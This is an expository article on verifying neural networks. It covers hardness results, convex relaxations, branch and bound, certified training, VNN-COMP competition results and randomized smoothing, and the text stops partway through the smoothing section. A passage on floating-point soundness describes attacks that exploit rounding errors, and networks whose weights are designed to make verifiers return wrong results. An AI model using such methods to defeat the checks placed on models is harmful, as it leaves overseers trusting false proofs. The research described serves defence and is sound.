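# Relaxations, probabilistic certificates and heuristic arguments in place of exact verification of neural networks

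## Why exact verification of neural networks is hard

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network satisfies a given property on every input in a given set. Testing checks the network only on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof also covers the untested ones, and there are infinitely many of these for a network that takes real numbers as input.

Early work dealt with small controllers and image classifiers. One standard test case, ACAS Xu, is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take the speeds and courses of two aircraft as input and recommend whether to turn. One desirable property is that such a network never outputs "clear of conflict" while an intruder approaches head-on at close range. For classifiers, the usual property to verify is robustness. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer,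 and a robustness proof shows that no change up to a given size will do so.

Exact verification means deciding such questions without ever erring or abstaining. This is computationally hard in the worst case, and it remains hard under nearly every restriction researchers have tried placing on the network.

### Networks, properties and verdicts

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result z. In most verification research that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

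ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If z is positive, the unit outputs z and is active. Otherwise, it outputs 0 and is inactive. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors. f is piecewise linear. It follows a single linear formula as long as no unit switches between active and inactive, and the formula changes when a unit switches.

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. It holds for a network f if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the robustness of an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels all lie within 0.01 of a given photograph, and Y might contain every output that gives the original label the highest score. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a violation. Most tools search for violations, so by convention "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a violation exists and "UNSAT"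 means that the property holds.

Exact verification requires a verifier that is both sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, and complete, meaning it certifies every true claim given enough time. Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. A certificate is a checkable object or computed bound that establishes the claim, with certainty or at a stated confidence. If a network violates its property, an input that produces the violation can serve as the certificate. For a safe network, the certificate might be a case analysis that rules out every possible violation.

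A proof that a verification procedure is sound does not always hold for the software that implements it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their procedure was sound and complete, but their prototype used floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. They left replaying the prototype's solutions in exact arithmetic to future work.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

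Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1], and two hidden units:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

We want to know how large y can get. Each of the two hidden units is either active or inactive, so there are four sign patterns, and y has a simple formula within each one.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Largest value of y |
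|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

(Where z1 or z2 is exactly 0, the neighbouring formulas agree, so either row can include the boundary.) The maximum of y is 2, so the property "y ≤ 2 for every input" holds. The property "y ≤ 1.9 for every input" fails, for example at the input (1, 0).

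Each row of the table is a linear programme, which maximises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Standard algorithms solve linear programmes quickly, so the difficulty is the number of rows. Units that never switch anywhere in X need no case split, so this number depends on the undecided units, whose input z can take either sign. With k undecided units there can be 2^k patterns. Copies of the small network placed side by side, each with its own pair of inputs, reach this number because every combination of signs occurs.

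Enumerating patterns is unnecessary in that example because the copies do not interact, so the maximum of their summed outputs is 2 times the number of copies. An exponential number of patterns makes enumeration slow, but it does not rule out a fast method. Arguing that no fast method exists requires complexity theory and networks whose units interact.

### What P, NP and coNP mean here

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this network have a violation in X?" is in NP because a violating input is a witness, which can be checked by running the network on it once.

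coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short witness. "Does the property hold on every input in X?" belongs here. One bad input refutes a wrong "yes", but a correct "yes" comes with no obvious short evidence, because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. They also mostly believe that NP ≠ coNP, which matters just as much for verification. If finding a violation is NP-complete, then confirming that a property holds is coNP-complete, and if NP ≠ coNP, some true properties have no short certificate in any efficiently checkable format. Even someone who knew that the network was safe might then have no proof of manageable length to show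 anyone else.

### Finding one violation

Let φ be a conjunction of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input and its output satisfy φ is NP-complete. Here φ describes a violation of the desired property, so the network is unsafe if φ is satisfiable.

Their argument translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", a literal being a variable or its negation, and the question is whether a single assignment makes every clause true. Give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that 1 − x represents a negation. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, build

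1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 even when two or three literals are true. The network's output is the sum of these values over the m clauses, so it reaches m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

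This works if the inputs are 0 or 1, but network inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and required its output to lie between 0 and ε, believing this would force x to be close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that it does not, since the requirement also holds at, for instance, x = 2ε, where both terms are zero. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

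Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, the claim that the problem lies in NP. A witness has to be short, but the original proof used the violating input as the witness without bounding the number of digits it might need. They instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which reduces the problem to a linear programme, as in the table above. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also derived the missing bound, showing that if a violation exists, then one exists that can be written with polynomially many digits. They noted that neither flaw put the theorem itself in doubt.

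### How simple a network can be and still be hard

With the proof repaired, one can ask which features of a network cause the hardness. Depth turns out not to be needed. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange built the one-hidden-layer network

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where every xᵢ ranges over [0, 1] and sⱼ is the sum of the three literals in clause j. Each bracket is the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it is at most ½ and reaches that value only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The subtracted terms are never negative, and at such a 0/1 point they all vanish only if every clause has a true literal. So y reaches n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The network has 2n + m ReLUs and one output, and asking whether that output ever hits a given number is already NP-hard.

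Exact verification is hard even for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational c and d. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even extremely narrow ReLU networks are intractable to verify, and concludes that limiting the width alone cannot make the problem easy.

Having few ReLUs does make exact verification easier. If their number is bounded by a constant, one can try every activation pattern, and the problem is in P. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that verifying a network of purely linear units requires only a linear programme. The networks people want to verify fit neither case.

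A network with few inputs cannot realise all 2^k patterns. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d), so for fixed d and ℓ one can enumerate them in polynomial time. But the exponent can make enumeration impractical. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs in 6 hidden layers, the expression comes to 50^30, or about 10^51, if the layers are of equal size. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that enumeration is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP. They also showed that verification stays NP-hard when the input dimension is constant and the depth may grow.

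### Approximating and counting

Perhaps a verifier should estimate a number instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For robustness, the natural quantity to estimate is r0, the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters the classifier's answer. A verifier might return a smaller value r, with a guarantee that no change up to size r alters the answer. The ratio r0/r then measures how much the guarantee understates the network's robustness at that input.

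*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the smallest adversarial change within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. At n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all inputs, because the proof is built on the set-cover problem of finding the fewest sets in a given family that together contain every element. The network has one input per set. Raising an input from 0 to 1 represents choosing that set and adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the change, and the output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The smallest adversarial change therefore corresponds to the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate.

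Froese and colleagues showed that even approximating a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Any such approximation, however loose, would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, and making that distinction is already hard.

Counting the inputs that violate a property requires more than deciding whether any exist. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in X, after rounding inputs to a finite grid. On the small network above, without rounding, the property "y ≤ 1" fails on exactly 5/16 of the input square. A user might well prefer that figure to a verdict of "unsafe", for instance when choosing between two networks that both have violations.

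Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs exactly is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that count witnesses, and its complete problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, since a count reveals whether any witness exists. Their proof depends on a one-to-one match between satisfying assignments and violating inputs in Katz and colleagues' 3-SAT construction, which contains the faulty sub-network. The match still seems to hold with Sälzer and Lange's replacement, because the inputs that meet the constraints are then exactly the 0/1 points that satisfy the formula. The theorem applies to exact counts, and estimating the violation rate by random sampling takes much less computation unless the rate is very small.

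### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All of these theorems show that some networks are hard to verify. The hard networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, which people don't train networks to do. The theorems leave open whether trained networks have structure that makes their properties easy to prove.

Katz and colleagues had mixed results running Reluplex on the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. Each network has only 300 hidden units, but naive enumeration could still mean 2^300 cases, about 10^90. On all 42 networks tested, Reluplex proved two properties stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often eliminate all the rest. But it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for another property and on the only network tried for a different one, and one successful proof for a single network took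 about 50 hours. Weng and colleagues reported fast lower bounds within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact value on small networks, much tighter than their own theorem allows anyone to guarantee in general.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, argues that the hardness of exact verification does not depend on weights lining up exactly in a way that training would never produce. In its setting, an adversary chooses a network, and Gaussian noise then perturbs every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time, the report argues, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. This is so even for one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, at a noise level of 2^−11, about 0.0005. By contrast, the simplex method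 for linear programmes is slow on specially built examples, but a little random noise in the numbers makes it fast on average.

The proof starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The network's largest output then differs between the two cases by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. It does rule out one popular explanation of why they might be easy, which is that training keeps their weights from lining up exactly. If they are easy, it must be because of something else training does to them.

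### What a verifier can give up

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Complete verifiers solve the exact problem but can take exponential time. They use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those it can rule out. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts them with incomplete verifiers, which use a polynomial-time relaxation instead of that search.

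An incomplete verifier checks a property on a simpler set of outputs that includes everything the network can produce and some outputs it can't. A "safe" result is therefore still a proof, but the verifier has to return "unknown" for some true properties.

Another approach, randomized smoothing, certifies a new classifier instead of the original model. The new classifier returns the answer the original gives most often when random noise is added to its input.

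Statistical methods test a sample of inputs, so they do not guarantee the property for every input. They draw the sample from a stated distribution and bound the failure probability, which is the chance that an input from that distribution violates the property. The bound comes with a confidence level because the sample might, by chance, contain unusually few violations.

Finally, a verifier can give up proof and use a heuristic argument, which estimates how a network behaves by assuming independence or randomness wherever nobody has pointed out any structure. The estimate can be wrong, and the argument can be revised when someone finds structure it missed.

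## Convex relaxations: proofs that may fail to decide

The set of outputs a ReLU network can produce is usually non-convex, and finding the largest value in it is the hard part of verification. A convex relaxation replaces that set with a larger convex one that is easier to optimise over. If the larger set contains a violation, the verifier returns "unknown".

Tighter relaxations include fewer outputs that the network cannot produce, but they take longer to compute. The two-input network from the previous section, whose output y never exceeds 2, is small enough that we can compare relaxations on it by hand.

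### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit and nothing else. Suppose a unit computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and each xᵢ lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. Then z lies in the interval

Σ wᵢcᵢ + b ± Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ

and the unit's output lies between the ReLU of the lower end and the ReLU of the upper end. Doing this for every layer costs about as much as running the network twice.

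In the example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2] and the interval bound is y ≤ 4. But y cannot reach 4, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x2 to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds lose the information that the two units share their inputs, and in a deep network this loss compounds from layer to layer.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a unit's input z and its output h. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the points (z, ReLU(z)) form a bent line from (l, 0) through the origin to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing that line is the triangle with those three corners:

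h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Units for which z never changes sign need no relaxation, because h is either always z or always 0. All the constraints are linear, so finding the largest output they allow is a linear programme.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper constraint becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Summing this over the two units gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The relaxation reaches 3, for example, at the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1 and the triangle allows each unit to output 1.5 instead of 1.

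The triangle needs values of l and u for every unit. Finding the tightest values requires solving two more linear programmes per unit, layer by layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a practical network can require millions of these programmes.

### Linear bound propagation

Faster verifiers keep one line above the bent line and one below it:

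αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

To bound an output from above, the verifier starts at the last layer and replaces each h with its upper line if h has a positive coefficient, or with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear formula in the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. The largest value of a linear formula over a box of inputs is easy to compute. For L layers of n units each, bounding every unit takes on the order of L² multiplications of n × n matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

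Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the algorithms differ in how they choose it. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN picks α separately for each unit, and its successor α-CROWN improves the choice by gradient ascent. In the example, the upper bound on y is again 3 because it uses only the upper lines. The lower bound depends on α. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives y ≥ (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 ≥ −1, whereas α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum.

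### Semidefinite relaxations

The equation h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the three conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. Only the third, which contains products of variables, is non-convex. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with an entry in a matrix P, so that the ReLU conditions become linear in the entries of P. If v is the vector (1, x1, x2, h1, h2), the true matrix of products is vvᵀ, which has rank 1. The relaxation drops the rank condition but still requires P to be positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a.

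Dropping the rank condition amounts to letting each variable be a vector and treating products as dot products. In the example, the largest value of y is then 1 + √2 (about 2.41), reached when x1 and x2 are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two real numbers of absolute value 1 cannot have a product of 0, as these vectors do, so the bound still exceeds the true maximum, but it is much tighter than 3.

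The drawback is the size of P, which has a row and a column for every unit. For a network with 10,000 units, P has 100 million entries, and a solver has to process it many times. Salman and colleagues leave semidefinite relaxations out of their own framework, and they also found it unclear how to extend these relaxations to other non-linear functions such as max-pooling.

### Branch and bound, and where exponential time returns

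The claim "y ≤ 2.5" is true, but the triangle bound of 3 does not prove it. The verifier can make progress by splitting the problem on the sign of z1.

If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is finished. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and the bound becomes y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = (3·x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). The verifier therefore splits this case again on the sign of z2. The output is y = 2·x1 where z2 ≥ 0 and y = x1 + x2 where z2 ≤ 0. Neither exceeds 2, so the claim holds.

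This method is called branch and bound. It needed three cases here instead of the four in the full table of sign patterns, because the relaxation settled the whole of z1 ≤ 0 in one step. The method is complete because once a case fixes the sign of every unit, nothing is left to relax and the linear programme is exact. Its running time depends on how early the relaxation can settle the cases.

Suppose a verifier must prove that the outputs of n separate copies of the example network sum to at most 2n + 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3n. Each copy that the verifier has not fully split can add 1 to the bound, but the claimed bound exceeds 2n by only 0.5. A verifier that splits on signs and uses the triangle relaxation therefore needs at least 3^n cases, or about 3.5 billion for 20 copies. A verifier that used the fact that the copies do not interact would need only the three cases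 for a single copy, which prove a bound of 2 for each. Proving the weaker bound of 3n requires no splitting, so the running time depends heavily on the gap between the claimed bound and the true maximum.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The fast verifiers of 2018 and 2019 solved their relaxations only approximately, so better solvers might have made their bounds much tighter. To test this, Salman and colleagues first proved that a large family of methods, including several based on the dual of the optimisation problem, can do no better than the best relaxation of each non-linear function taken separately. For ReLU units, that relaxation is the triangle. They then computed the triangle bound exactly, with the tightest l and u for every hidden unit. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

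For each network, they bounded the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify. The table shows some of their results for classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had only an hour per problem, so it often returned a range.

| Training | Largest pixel change | Ordinary error | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, fast approximation |
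|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| for certification | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the relaxation exactly narrowed the gap in every row, but by less than half for the first three networks. In a second experiment, on ten images per dataset, the team compared the largest change that each relaxation could certify as harmless with the smallest harmful change that an attack found. On MNIST, the certified change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's for networks trained normally or on attacked images. Part of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss smaller harmful changes, but the ranges in the table show that much of it comes from the relaxation.

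### Relaxing more than one number at a time

The triangle describes each unit by its single number z, which causes most of the slack in the example. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a relaxation that still handles one unit at a time but uses all of that unit's inputs. For the example network, this adds the constraints h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which sum to y ≤ 2, the exact answer. The fast algorithm built on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

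Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several units of a layer jointly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) give the example of the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. They cite a theorem from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function. A relaxation that links the unit's output to the whole preceding layer gives the exact bound of 1.

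But Mao and colleagues proved that even the best relaxation of whole layers can have an arbitrarily large error on some networks. In their main example, the first part of a network produces pairs (u1, u2) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The second part computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. So the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant multiplies the error by the same constant.

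Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem either. If each joint constraint covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, one can insert layers that copy their input between two parts of the network until no constraint spans both. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs. The barrier remains even with unlimited computing power.

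Computing the best relaxation of a layer must be NP-hard, because that relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange's construction turns any 3-SAT formula into such a network. The best layer-wise relaxation can still save work inside branch and bound. Mao and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, it never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. They leave practical algorithms that exploit this to future work.

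### Certified training

Changing the network can also narrow the gap, as the last row of the table of robust errors shows. Certified training computes a relaxation's bounds during training and minimises the loss on the worst outputs that those bounds allow. The resulting weights keep the relaxation tight. For the network trained this way, the triangle bound was within 3 percentage points of the true robust error, and the exact solver finished within its time limit.

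A network can withstand attacks even when the verifier's bounds are too loose to certify it. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, compares a network trained on attacked images with networks trained for certification, on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The network trained on attacked images classified 98.95% of test images correctly under attack, but the verifier could certify almost none of them. The best of the networks trained for certification had a certified accuracy of 98.52%, meaning the verifier proved that it classifies that share of test images correctly under every allowed change.

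Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy, severely in small networks. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, it raised the ordinary error of the 100-unit network from 2.05% to 4.09% for changes of up to 0.1, 15.72% for 0.2 and 39.22% for 0.3. Newer methods, tested on other networks, do much better. *CTBENCH* reports an ordinary accuracy of 99.18% at 0.1, against 99.50% for standard training. At 0.3 the best certified accuracy was 93.95%, so the ordinary error cannot have been above about 6%. Plain interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, reached a certified accuracy of 93.8% at 0.3 when properly tuned.

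Colour photographs are harder for certified training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a leading certified-training method kept 36.11% accuracy under attack when each pixel could change by 8/255. The share of images with a proof of correct classification cannot be higher. Ordinary training reaches 93.2% to 95.6% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, according to *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024). The gap overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the first figure was measured under attack. But *CTBENCH* also found that certified training is still less accurate on unaltered images than the best methods that train on attacked images.

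### What current verifiers can settle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on a common set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation inside branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses this design. It settled 2,575 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

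| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Input dimensions | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | correct collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | correct label for a region around a sentence | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| cGAN | generated image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CORA | correct image label under small changes | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
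| CIFAR-100 | correct image label under small changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Reluplex timed out on some properties of ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark, but in 2025 three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks are among the largest in the table, but only five of their inputs vary. The CIFAR-100 networks are smaller but take 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN left 35.5% of those instances undecided. That share would be lower for randomly chosen images, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

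One benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of random 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proofs. Three tools settled all 100 instances, which have at most 100 variables. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe how worst-case difficulty grows with size. Other tools did far worse. PyRAT, which ranked third overall, verified only 9 of the 50 networks that have no violation.

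The main track of the 2026 edition grew to 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, although some of the properties tested on it let only a single pixel vary. α,β-CROWN won again (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A deliberately simple baseline, which runs an attack and then linear bound propagation without branching, came ninth of thirteen.

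### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to relax because their attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other and apply non-linear functions other than ReLU. The two vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the property to be verified allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

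No benchmark in the 2025 competition verifies a language model that generates text. The closest is SafeNLP, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a network with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether the sentence asks a chatbot if it is human. The verifier examines only this second network. To define the region around a sentence, the designers generated variants of it by changing characters or words and by paraphrasing, and took the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it does not cover paraphrases that the language model places outside the box.

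This is far from certifying a model with billions of parameters, and scale is only part of the difficulty. Verification also requires precisely defined sets of inputs and allowed outputs. "Every pixel within 1/255" is precise enough, but nobody has defined the set of harmless answers to a question that precisely.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Incompleteness does not weaken the proofs a verifier does find. When a sound verifier certifies an image, no change within the stated limit alters the label, including untested changes and those an attacker designs after reading the proof. The next section covers certificates obtained by adding noise, which apply to a different classifier and hold only with high probability.

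However, most of these proofs describe the network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it in floating-point arithmetic. The verifier's own calculations usually round as well. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these rounding errors. Given a trained network, their method searches for inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claim is false. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

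*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an attack that found violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images. The inputs that Jia and Rinard attacked were synthetic, and their violations fell outside the certified region of any actual test image, so one might call those cases artificial.

The competition had this problem too in 2025, when some violations appeared on one type of hardware but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify which software replays each reported violation. The input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. If the resulting output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the replay uses floating-point arithmetic and borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

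To remain sound despite rounding errors, the verifier can compute with intervals instead of single rounded numbers, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, and widen the intervals to cover the rounding errors the network makes when it runs. Jia and Rinard conclude that reliable verification requires an accurate or conservative model of this kind for all floating-point computations involved. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, but as of 2026 only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not on the GPUs that make large networks feasible to verify. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter when a proof leaves a wide margin, but the networks that Jia and Rinard built show why a wide margin is no defence against a supplier who designs the weights to make the verifier return a wrong result.

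Verifiers can also be wrong for reasons other than rounding. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be false. The reason may be that NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was created by its team in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Kaulen and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof with every claim that a property holds, so that a separate and much simpler program could check it.

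## Randomized smoothing: certifying a noise-averaged model

Convex relaxations are computed layer by layer, and their bounds usually get looser as the network grows. Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Its certificate applies to a new, smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original model predicts most often on noisy copies of the input.

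Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing and proved a guarantee for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the largest radius that the method can guarantee, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

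Let f be the original model, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then g returns A on every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

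Distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

This is a simplified form of the theorem. The general form also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q = 1 − p reduces this to σΦ⁻¹(p).

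### Why the radius holds

Suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred at x + δ, and g still returns A if f returns A on more than half of them. We know only that f returns A with probability at least p when the noise is centred at x. To prove that g still returns A, we therefore look for the worst case, which is the f that satisfies this bound but returns A least often when the noise is centred at x + δ.

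The worst f has to return A somewhere, with total probability p around x. It does the most damage by returning A at the points that the move makes relatively rare. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² )

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a flat cut through the input space. It returns A on the near side and another class on the far side, and the cut lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so that A has probability exactly p. Moving the centre towards the cut by ‖δ‖ reduces the probability of A to

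Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This lower bound is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, A still has a probability of at least Φ(0.33), or about 63%, after a change of length 1.

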